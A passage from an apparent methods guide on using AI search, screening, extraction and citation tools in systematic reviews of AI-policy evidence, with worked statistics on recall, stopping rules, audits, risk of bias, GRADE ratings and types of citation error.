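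### Databases or a conversational search tool

A database search uses a string of terms that anyone can read and rerun, whereas a conversational tool takes a question in ordinary language and returns the studies it ranks highest. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Cochrane reviews. Across 720 responses, the chatbots found on average 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. The main problem was omission, as the chatbots seldom cited studies that the reviewers had considered and rejected.

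Repeating a question also changed the answer. For each pair of responses to the same question, the researchers divided the number of Cochrane studies found in both by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. If two officials put the same question to Gemini, only a little over half of the Cochrane studies they found between them would, on average, appear in both responses.

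Specialised research assistants can also miss many eligible studies. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) ran the questions from four finished reviews through Elicit in early 2025. Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. This comparison favours the original searches, because it counted only eligible studies that they or Elicit had found. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, and 41.8% of the records it selected were relevant, compared with under 8% of those from the original searches.

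Elicit failed to retrieve 91 of the studies in the original reviews. Of these, 76 were in the index it searches but fell outside the 500 records it ranked as most relevant. Lau and Golder note that this ranking step is less transparent and reproducible than an ordinary database search. The limit has since risen. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review with searches from 2026, had Elicit rank 5,000 records for one question, though it also used conventional searches.

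Results for "deep research" agents depend heavily on what they are measured against. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports that the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. Newer agents reached 25%, mainly by listing more papers. But *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that people also cite papers for reasons other than topical relevance, such as crediting software, so an agent that fails to reproduce a reference list hasn't necessarily missed evidence. This objection applies less to comparisons with Cochrane reviews, whose lists follow written criteria. The same paper describes a system that reads a whole article and follows citation links, which raised recall about tenfold over plain keyword search. For a ministry, a conversational tool seems to be a useful supplement to a database search but a poor replacement for one.

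### Search strings written by a model

A team can also keep searching a database but let a model write the search string. This preserves the main advantage of the traditional method, since a librarian can read the string, correct it and run it again.

In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of a search string into steps. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, stated the review's objective, extracted the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, listed synonyms for each concept and joined them into a string. Mean recall over 81 published medical reviews was 0.87, compared with 0.10 for a single direct request to the larger GPT-4o. Of the 81 strings, 62 found every study in the review and three found none. A team that doesn't already know which studies its search should find might not notice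 that the string had missed them all, because a bad string can still return hundreds of plausible records.

The 0.87 is probably optimistic for a new review. The model derived each objective from the finished article's title and abstract, which a team starting a review doesn't have, and the researchers excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records. One of the failures they examined occurred because a paper wrote "workers" instead of "adults". That kind of failure is probably more common in AI policy. Earlier findings have also been hard to reproduce. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports significantly lower recall in an attempt to reproduce the first large study of model-written search strings.

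### The pull of highly cited papers

Models that suggest references from memory favour papers that are already highly cited. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asking GPT-4 to replace them. Among the suggested papers that exist, the median citation count was 1,326 higher than among the papers originally cited, and the preference persisted after controls for publication year and venue. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference across scientific fields in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers.

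Evidence is mixed on whether models cite newer or older papers than people do. GPT-4o's references across all fields were newer than the human ones, while GPT-4's references for machine-learning papers were older. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that six models chose older papers than human authors did in research on language processing. One possible explanation for the older references is that a model working from memory cannot draw on anything published after its training, which matters most in a field that moves quickly. A model's reference list on AI policy is therefore more likely to be outdated than to favour recent work too heavily.

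Liu and colleagues also sorted citations by purpose. When human authors disputed or contrasted a finding, they tended to cite recent, little-known work. The models' bias toward popular, older papers was strongest for these citations. Such a model would tend to leave out a new study on licensing that contradicts a famous one.

A search tool supplies newer papers, but it doesn't necessarily remove models' shared preference for certain papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 real papers with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten. The models favoured largely the same papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of all citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference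 on the same sets, although one of them did most of the work. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration over random choice.

All the papers were on one technical subject, so the size of the effect in policy research is unknown. In pilot runs without the cap of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Asking a tool for "the ten most relevant studies" is therefore much more open to this bias than asking it to keep every record that meets written criteria.

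### Screening by people, by models and by both

According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane allows one person to screen titles and abstracts when the usual two are not feasible, but requires two people to make the final decision on full texts.

A second screener catches many of the relevant studies that a single screener misses. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 people made almost 25,000 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Individual reviewers also vary widely. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites earlier studies in which the recall of single reviewers ranged from 47% to 90%.

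Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 real reviews and found an error rate of 10.76%. This rate counts both relevant records that a reviewer excluded and records that a reviewer kept but the team later rejected, so it isn't the share of relevant studies that reviewers miss. The second kind probably makes up most of the errors, since about 18% of records passed abstract screening and only 5.5% reached the final reviews. The rate also leaves out studies that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because the data didn't identify them as errors.

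Tests of screening by AI models vary in size and method. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* covers 23 Cochrane reviews, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compares three models on five reviews, and *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tests GPT-4o on one review and two updates. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* is a review that used a model with a human check. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* provides a human comparison, since an online crowd screened every record from the search. The table compares their results with those of Gartlehner and colleagues.

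| Who screened | Material | Recall | Handling of irrelevant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2,000 abstracts | 86.6% | Specificity 79.2% |
| Two people | The same abstracts | 97.5% | Specificity 68.7% |
| Online crowd | 10,198 records, one review | 89% | Specificity 96% |
| Best combinations of model and prompt | 119,695 records, 23 reviews | 75.6–100% | Precision 0.4–9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Five reviews | 90–100% | Workload cut by 62–97% |
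| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same five reviews | 90–100% | Workload cut by 65–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | The same five reviews | 77–89% | Workload cut by 76–99% |
| GPT-4o | One review and two updates | 100% | Workload cut by 65–85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a human check | One review | 100% | Specificity about 84% at each step |

The better models match or beat one person on recall, and some match two people. But a team can't know in advance where its own review will fall in a range such as 76% to 100%. Measured recall also depends on which records count as correct. GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in the review, but across the updates it kept between 58% and 100% of the records that people had passed on the abstract alone. These are medical reviews, where "randomised trial in adults" is a fairly clear criterion, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Current models may well do better,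 but "empirical study of the effects of licensing" is a harder criterion to apply.

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse selection with newer models. The researchers gave three models 200 articles per question, which included 91.7% of the eligible studies on average, and asked for a report naming the studies that the model included. The reports listed only 48% to 51% of the eligible studies. GPT-5.4 still listed 48% when it received only the eligible studies. A separate workflow that screened articles one at a time accepted only 49% of the eligible studies it had retrieved. The instructions may partly explain the contrast with the table, because the researchers who compared Llama, Gemini and Qwen had refined their prompts to put recall first. A review team should do the same and tell the model to keep doubtful records.

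How a team combines a model with a person matters as much as how good each of them is. Suppose a person has 86.6% recall, a model has 90%, and their errors are independent. If either can keep a record, together they miss about 1.3% of the relevant studies (0.134 × 0.10). If the person sees only the records the model kept, they miss about 22% (1 − 0.866 × 0.90). In practice, a vague abstract will mislead both of them, so the two results would be closer together. Only the second arrangement spares the person from reading every record.

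### When to stop reading

Many teams use a compromise called priority screening. A model ranks the unread records, people screen from the top, and the model updates the ranking after each batch. The team saves work only if it stops before screening every record, and it has to decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant studies remain.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) show in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* why common rules of thumb for when to stop screening fail. One rule estimates the number of relevant studies from a random sample and stops when the team has found 95% of that number. In their example, with 20,000 records, 500 relevant studies and a sample of 1,000, the rule stops too early 48% of the time and saves no work 29% of the time. Another rule stops after a set number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 100. Such a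 run suggests that relevant studies are rare among the unread records, but the number missed also depends on how many records are unread. If 2% of them are relevant, the team misses 200 studies when 10,000 records are unread and ten when 500 are.

They propose a statistical stopping rule instead. The team sets a target recall, such as 95%, and a confidence level. At some point it stops following the ranking and reads a random sample of the remaining records. It then calculates the probability of finding so few relevant studies in that sample if recall were still below the target. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probabilities for draws without replacement. At a 95% confidence level, the team can stop screening if this probability is under 5%.

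This rule saved an average of 17% of the work on test data, far less than the 60% that the UN Panel mentions for AI-assisted screening. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* compares 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets and finds only one that reliably meets its recall target, and that one stops late. Scotti and colleagues found 96 published reviews that used automatic exclusion. Of these, 57 did not state when the software stopped showing records to people, and only seven discussed the possible bias.

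### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose a search on licensing returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, and a model screens them with 95% recall and 95% specificity. The model keeps 190 relevant records and 490 irrelevant ones, so people have 680 to read. It excludes the other 9,320, including 10 relevant ones.

The team doesn't know about the ten missing studies, so it audits the exclusions by reading a random sample of 500. Each missing study has a 500/9,320, or 5.4%, chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of them is about (1 − 0.054)¹⁰, or 58%, so the audit is more likely than not to find nothing wrong.

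The audit could also find no errors even if many more studies had been missed. By the statistical rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%, and 0.6% of 9,320 is about 56 missed studies (the exact hypergeometric calculation gives 54). Recall could therefore be as low as 190/(190 + 56), or 77%. To show with an error-free audit that recall is at least 95%, the team would have to read about 2,200 exclusions. A sample that large would probably include some of the ten missing studies, and the team would then need to read still more.

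### Why recall does not reveal bias

Recall is the share of relevant studies that screening keeps, regardless of what those studies found. For example, a review might cover 20 studies of equal size on whether licensing reduces harm. Twelve find an effect of 0.3 on a common scale and eight find none, so the average is 12 × 0.3/20, or 0.18. If screening loses four of the studies that found no effect, recall is 80% and the average rises to 3.6/16, or 0.225. A minister would then see an effect a quarter larger than the full evidence supports. If screening loses four of the positive studies instead, recall is still 80% but the average falls to 0.15.

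High recall limits the distortion. At 95% recall, with one null study missing, the average would be 0.189. But the team can't tell from the recall figure whether the average is distorted or in which direction. The losses may not be random either, since a search string that contains "benefit" or "reduction" will favour papers that report one. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites one study in which screening by a single person substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none.

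*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends that teams track both the pooled estimate and the number of studies, and continue screening until both have settled. The protocol should state in advance how much error is acceptable. Reviews of AI policy often have no pooled estimate, but a running count of positive, null and negative findings would serve a similar purpose.

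### Checks before the search is final

The easiest check is a known-item test. The team lists studies it already knows are relevant and sees whether the search finds them and the screener keeps them. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its search found 145 of 146 known studies, but says this is not an independent estimate because the author chose the search terms using known studies that earlier searches had missed. A team can avoid this problem by developing the search string with half of its list and testing it on the other half. The studies that experts can name are usually the famous ones, which models find most easily, so the list should include some obscure items, such as a Chinese paper, a company report and a study that found no effect.

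An audit of excluded records should sample separately from preprints, non-English papers and records that the model almost kept, because a simple random sample will consist mostly of obviously irrelevant papers. It should also note what each wrongly excluded study found. In the example with 20 studies, if four were lost at random, all four would come from the eight null studies only about 1.4% of the time, so recovering even four studies and finding them all null would be a strong warning that the losses were not random. Reference lists are a good place to look for wrongly excluded studies. Affengruber and colleagues describe a review in which two screeners had wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because of uninformative titles and abstracts, and checking the reference lists of the included studies recovered all 11.

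The team should also archive its searches. For a database, it should save the exact search string, the date and every record returned, with the decision on each. For a conversational tool, it should also save the prompt, the model version and the complete answer, because the answer may be impossible to reproduce. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians gave identical prompts to six tools in 2024, and most of the tools gave different people largely different citations. With a full archive, another team can rescreen the 9,320 excluded records when a better model appears or someone disputes the result.

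## Extracting results and judging the quality of studies

Once the team reviewing the evidence on licensing has chosen which studies to include, it has to extract their results and decide how far to trust each study. Another search may find a missed study, but a miscopied number is harder to notice because it looks like every other number in the extraction table and few readers check it against the original paper.

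### How one wrong entry changes a conclusion

For each study, the team records what the researchers compared, how and when they measured the outcome, and the result for each group. For example, a study might compare AI products in a country that requires licences with products in a country that doesn't, counting how many in each country were involved in a serious incident within a year.

| Products | Licence required | No licence |
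|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 400 (3%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Powerful general-purpose models | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Everything else | 6 of 350 (1.7%) | 24 of 550 (4.4%) |

The overall risk ratio is 3% divided by 5%, or 0.6, so the licensed products were 40% less likely to be involved in an incident. The paper might also mention that inspectors visited 200 of the licensed products. If the extractor uses 200 as the denominator, the licensed rate becomes 6% and the ratio 1.2, so licensing wrongly appears to increase harm. Swapping the two columns creates the same false impression, with a ratio of 1.67.

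An extractor who copies only the first row would enter "40% fewer", which is arithmetically correct but doesn't answer the minister's question. The minister wants to license powerful models, and the study found no difference for those. With six incidents on each side, it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, so the entry should be "unclear".

### Models and people as extractors

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test under working conditions. It compared two methods side by side in six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. A version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them in one method, while people did all the work in the other. The AI-assisted method was accurate for 91.0% of items and the human-only method for 89.0%. Major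 errors affected 2.5% of items with AI assistance and 2.7% without it. At about 148 items per study, that is roughly four major errors per study with either method. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

The two error rates add up to 20%, and the methods disagreed on 22.8% of the items. This suggests that they seldom made the same mistake, so comparing them would expose most of the errors. Comparing two models may expose a smaller share. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, had both models extract 48 items from each of eight studies of knee surgery. Both were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields (82%), and neither was fully correct in 45 of the other 69. The grading was strict, and many of these were partial answers that lacked a minor detail, but a team that checked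 only the fields where the models disagreed could have missed many of them.

That paper also shows why extractors should not rely on abstracts. Its abstract gives 95.1% as the share of fields in which at least one model was fully correct, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%.

Average accuracy across all fields can hide poor accuracy in the fields that matter, since a study's country and design are easier to find than its results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background items without error but only 64.4% of outcome items. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that cost data had the most incorrect extractions, at about 25%. Both studies tested older models. The newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro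 did better on outcomes (both correct in 86% of fields) than on the details of repeat operations (69%). Models may make the most errors on whatever papers report least uniformly.

Models also have trouble with missing information. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that the model gave false answers more often when the paper didn't report the item. In a test of Elicit and ChatGPT, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found seven invented entries, 4% of the extracted data (*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*). They propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person reconcile the results. This fits the evidence on overlapping errors and keeps the first person from seeing the model's answer. Someone who only checks a filled-in table may accept too much of it. The prompt should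 allow "not reported" as an answer and ask for the passage behind every number.

### Rating the risk of bias

Reviewers usually judge risk of bias with a standard form. RoB 2, the form for randomised trials, covers randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of outcomes and selective reporting. Some questions have answers a reader can look up, such as whether a computer generated the random sequence. Others require judgement, such as whether the missing patients could have changed the result, and trained reviewers often disagree about them.

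Findings on how well AI models judge the quality of studies vary. Lettner and colleagues, quoted in HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026), conclude that AI can reliably support the objective parts of the assessment but remains limited in interpretive judgements. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues, who developed otto-SR, the agent system that reproduced an issue of Cochrane reviews, report the highest agreement. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first posted in June 2025, they compared the system's ratings of 345 studies with a human reference standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for a form for observational studies and 0.74 for a form for studies of diagnostic tests.

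Cao's team measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that corrects for chance and stays high when nearly all studies get the same rating. Suppose 95 of 100 studies have a low risk of bias and five have a high risk, and a model rates all 100 as low. Gwet's coefficient is then about 0.95, while Cohen's kappa, another common measure of agreement beyond chance, is zero. The model has missed all five of the flawed studies it was meant to find. A team that tests a model on its own review should therefore also count how many of the high-risk studies the model identifies.

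### The case for automating the whole review

Otto-SR provides the best evidence for automation because its developers tested people on the same tasks. Across 4,495 data points from seven reviews, it extracted 93.1% correctly, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. In screening, it also kept more of the relevant studies (96.7% against 81.7%) at almost the same specificity. When it updated the twelve Cochrane reviews in one issue, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance in a third. If updating changes a quarter of the reviews in an issue this way, leaving reviews alone for years is also a risk.

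Human reviews are also an imperfect standard for comparison. The GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026) summarises a living review by Lesley Uttley and her team, which drew on 485 articles to list 67 problems that can make systematic reviews unreliable. Sceptics of automation have to show that a model makes worse errors than the people it would replace, which is getting hard to do for data extraction from medical trials.

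Most criticisms concern the scope of the result. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes Justin Clark of Bond University, who objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", screening and extraction. Cao's team later added risk-of-bias ratings, which answers part of the objection, but people still have to frame the question, design the search and write the conclusions. The later version of the paper states that two people verified the screening and extraction before the meta-analyses, so the twelve updated reviews show what the system can do with human checking. Cao, presenting the work under the same title in May 2026, wrote of "superhuman performance" and didn't mention this check.

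Outsiders have had little chance to test otto-SR. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* says that the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026, and the librarian who compiled the page could not assess it in July 2025 for lack of access. Cochrane considered otto-SR for its own trial of AI tools. Slides from the National Academies show that it was one of nine shortlisted tools and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, but that Cochrane ranked two others highest. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, said in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that there is no evidence base for "a blanket roll-out for any of these tools".

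On MetaSyn, the benchmark on which newer models listed only about half of the eligible studies, AI reports also often reached different conclusions from the published meta-analyses. Xie and colleagues labelled the main conclusion of each meta-analysis as positive, negative or mixed, and the AI report's conclusion matched in 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the system. The reports covered between 27% and 36% of the published key findings. A commissioner could not have relied on a report's organisation to judge how complete it was. Two research agents wrote some of the best-organised reports, scoring about 4 out of 5 for structure, but listed the fewest eligible studies, 30% and 27%. Reports that a model wrote in a single pass scored between 2.5 and 3.1 for structure and listed 42% to 51% of eligible studies.

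These systems worked mainly from titles and abstracts, and MetaSyn doesn't test number extraction or risk-of-bias ratings, so its results don't contradict the otto-SR figures. They show that a review can be poor even when its components are good.

### Why evidence on AI is harder to extract

Clinical trials are well suited to data extraction because researchers follow reporting standards, register their outcomes and usually give the number of patients and events in each group. Evidence for AI policy comes largely from benchmarks, red-team reports, surveys, case studies and forecasts, which have no common format.

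A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, looks the most like a trial, but its result depends on the model's tools, time limit and number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. One paper could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task. An extraction table with a single column for "success rate" would wrongly show a large disagreement between them.

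In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. A success proves that the failure is possible, but without a count of failed attempts and some idea of how ordinary users behave, it is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. Case studies have the same limit. Forecasts contain no observed outcome to extract. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) contrasts a McKinsey projection that generative AI could automate up to 30% of work hours by 2030 with a Danish study of about 25,000 workers, which found no significant change in hours or wages within the first year. The two cover different periods and tools, so they don't conflict, but a table that put both under "effect on employment" would make them appear to.

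A test at the UK Health Security Agency shows that AI can extract data poorly when study designs vary. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, used Llama 3, an open model now well out of date, to extract data from 24 studies of seven designs, from randomised trials to interviews and simulations. Only 42% of the 173 fields were fully accurate, and 21% had major errors. The model described outcomes fully accurately for only one of the 24 studies, although reviewers considered half of its answers acceptable. When the team ran each extraction ten times, an average of seven runs gave the same answer. A current model would probably do much better, but the test still shows that accuracy can differ between fields. The model usually found the study's objective and setting but often got the intervention wrong.

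Shafqat and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents. The benchmark covered a subject close to AI policy, with 244 research papers, industry reports, policy briefs and media articles on AI and work. No system did best on every task. The extraction test covered titles, authors, dates and similar details, not results. Even so, three of the systems gave the correct year for only 68% to 74% of the media articles, and GPT-5's accuracy on policy briefs was 32%. A wrong year is a serious error because findings on AI go out of date quickly.

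The categories also need checking. Shafqat and colleagues define industry reports as reports that are produced by firms and make claims linked to profit, but their examples include the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics alongside McKinsey and LinkedIn. Anyone who used this category to identify commercial interests would suspect the Bureau of Labor Statistics as much as McKinsey.

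### Synthesis without numbers

Qualitative synthesis combines findings that can't be pooled statistically. Reviewers label passages from interviews, case studies or other texts, group the labels into themes and compare the themes across studies. With some methods, reviewers mainly collect what the studies found, while with others they develop an interpretation that none of the studies contains, so there may be no single right answer against which to score a model.

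Human-written reviews are a weak baseline for judging AI. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 328 software engineering reviews that could not identify the synthesis method in 274 of them, and warns that models could amplify such weaknesses. In the paper's two trials, researchers gave the models whole articles and skipped data extraction. This saves time but leaves no table for tracing themes back to particular studies. The same prompt may also produce a different answer next time, as with conversational search tools.

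In the tests by Shafqat and colleagues, two expert reviewers scored the systems' analysis of each document from 1 to 5. Summaries of methods and key findings averaged about 4. Future directions averaged between 2.9 and 3.5, and the accounts of the studies' limitations were similarly thin. The reviewers didn't calculate how well they agreed on these scores, so small differences mean little, but the pattern matches the risk-of-bias results, because models describe what a study did better than they judge its flaws. When the systems combined all the sources, they acknowledged contradictions between them but gave little attention to workers' well-being. A team can catch such omissions by listing the themes it expects before it reads the model's version, and by asking which studies support or contradict each theme.

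### Appraising studies of AI

Existing risk-of-bias forms don't cover several problems common in research on AI, so a team reviewing licensing has to add its own questions.

Reviewers should record the exact model version each study tested, the date of the test, and whether the version is still in use. Otto-SR's published results came from GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to UBC Wiki, so they probably understate what a similar system could do now. A result from an obsolete model can still show that something was possible by a certain date, but it is weak evidence that current models can't do a task or still have a flaw.

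A high score may also reflect memory if the test questions or their answers were in the training data, a problem known as leakage. Shafqat and colleagues checked for this by comparing media articles from before and after April 2025, the latest training cutoff among three of the systems. GPT-5's accuracy was 74.9% on the older articles and 86.7% on the newer ones, and they concluded that earlier exposure had not inflated the results. But they note that the newer articles were easier to process, and that difference could hide some leakage. Pizard and colleagues avoided the problem more convincingly by comparing the models' work with an unpublished human synthesis.

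The team must also check whether several publications describe the same dataset. The otto-SR preprint, its later version and the 2026 conference abstract all report the same 93.1% and 79.7%. A search tool may return all three, and a model that extracts them one by one may record them as three separate studies. Pooling three copies of one result would make its confidence interval about 42% narrower (1 − 1/√3) without adding any information. Overlap is often harder to spot in AI evidence, because separate papers may test different models on the same benchmark, whose errors then affect all their results.

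Developer-produced evidence, meaning findings about an AI system published by the company that built it, is common in AI policy because companies have access to unreleased models, usage records and internal incident reports. Evidence about research tools can also come from their developers. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* notes that no full independent report supports the company's own claim that Elicit is 13% to 26% more accurate than trained staff.

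It is reasonable to include evidence that AI companies produce about their own systems, since a review of frontier AI would otherwise have little to say about the newest ones. But accepting this evidence at face value would let the companies shape the evidence for their own regulation, so a reasonable approach is to label it in the extraction table and appraise it on what outsiders can check. This includes whether the company published the test questions, prompts and number of attempts, whether it chose the measure before seeing the results, whether it reports every test it ran, and whether anyone without a financial tie has repeated the work. The team should also extract the results separately from the company's interpretation, since industry-sponsored medical research has a record of conclusions that go further than the data.

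A finding against the company's interest deserves somewhat more trust, but that interest can be hard to identify. A report that a model can help with cyberattacks may embarrass its developer, but it also advertises the model's capabilities and may support licensing rules that a large company can afford and a small rival can't. However much the team trusts developer-produced studies, it should run the synthesis with and without them, publish both versions, and tell the minister if the case for licensing holds only when they are included.

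### Rating certainty with GRADE

Risk of bias concerns single studies. GRADE, the system that many health organisations use, rates how certain a whole body of evidence is about a particular outcome. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, in any of five areas:

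- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, when the people, interventions or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is too wide to settle the matter
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished

They can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if a larger dose has a larger effect, or if the remaining biases would have worked against the result.

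GRADE was developed for medical treatments, so applying it to a benchmark takes some improvisation. Suppose the ministry is considering making a safety filter a condition of a licence, and the only evidence is a paper in which a developer sent 200 requests for help with cyberattacks to its own model, with and without the filter. The model complied with 30 requests (15%) without the filter and 6 (3%) with it. The minister wants to know whether requiring the filter would reduce harm from cyberattacks.

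Since the filter was the only difference between the two conditions, the team can treat the test like a randomised trial and start the rating at high. The team takes off one level for risk of bias, because the developer wrote the requests and scored the answers itself. Inconsistency doesn't arise with a single study. The team takes off two more levels for very serious indirectness, because the test measured answers to test requests rather than attacks, and real attackers would rephrase their requests or switch to a model without a filter. The final rating is very low.

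The precision of the result depends on whether the 200 requests are independent, a detail that is easy to miss in extraction. If they are, the 95% interval for the 12-percentage-point reduction is roughly 6.5 to 17.5 points, which is precise enough. But if the developer made them by rewording 20 basic requests ten times each, the test may provide little more information than 20 requests would. The interval would then run from about −5 to 29 points, and the team would have to mark the evidence down for imprecision too. Publication bias is also a concern because a company has little reason to publish a test of a filter that failed, but the rating is already at the bottom of the scale.

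The evidence is direct if the outcome is narrowed to whether this filter makes this version of the model refuse more requests of this kind. If the 200 requests are independent, only the deduction for risk of bias remains, and certainty is moderate. In GRADE's standard wording, the filter "probably" reduces compliance with such requests, while the evidence on harm from cyberattacks is "very uncertain". If an independent laboratory confirmed the result with its own requests, the team could restore the level it deducted for bias, and the rating for real-world harm would rise to low. Raising it further would require evidence about actual attacks.

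## Checking that citations exist and support the claim

Once the evidence on licensing is in the extraction table, a language model may draft the text and add references. A reader who doubts a sentence will follow its reference, which has to lead to a real study that supports the sentence. Checking that the study exists usually takes a minute or two in a database. People more often skip checking that it supports the sentence, because that requires reading the relevant part of the study.

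### Four kinds of citation error

| Error | Example from the licensing review | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A study that nobody wrote, credited to a real law professor and a real journal | Look for the work itself |
| Wrong details | A real study with the wrong year, authors or journal | Compare the reference with the publisher's page |
| Unsupported citation | The two-country study of AI products, cited for the claim that licensing makes powerful models safer, although it found no difference for them | Read the results |
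| Inherited error | A figure from a summary that had misreported the original study | Trace the figure to where it first appeared |

A model working from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. References follow a strict format, so the result usually looks right, with a researcher who works on the subject, a journal that covers it and a plausible title, but the paper may not exist. A well-known researcher's name is not evidence that the reference is genuine. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

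Wrong details can arise in the same way when the model has only partly memorized a work. In practice, the first two errors overlap. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 false citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66% were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several fields wrong. A workable rule is to count a reference as a real work with wrong details only if a reader can tell which work the writer meant. Otherwise the team should treat it as fabricated, because nobody can check a claim against a study they can't identify.

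A model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim even when it has the right study open. Xiao and Yu's experiments showed that a model may open a document without using it. It may write the claim first and attach the nearest source it has found, or combine three sources in a paragraph and put a reference on the wrong sentence. It may also apply a finding to cases the researchers didn't study.

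People misreport sources too. In the trial by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, the human extractors made some major errors even with each paper in front of them. An author who adds a reference from memory late in drafting probably does worse.

Inherited errors are the hardest to notice because the citation can be flawless. For example, the paper on knee surgery mentioned earlier gives a higher figure in its abstract than its results table supports. A review that quotes the abstract would cite a real paper, with correct details, for a number that does appear in it. A model or person that reads abstracts, news stories or other reviews instead of the original studies will pass on mistakes like this one.

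### Why web search helps with some errors more than others

A model with a search tool can copy titles and links from pages it has found, which should greatly reduce fabricated citations and, to a lesser extent, wrong details. But the model still has to choose which page to cite for each sentence, and finding a page does not test whether it supports the claim.

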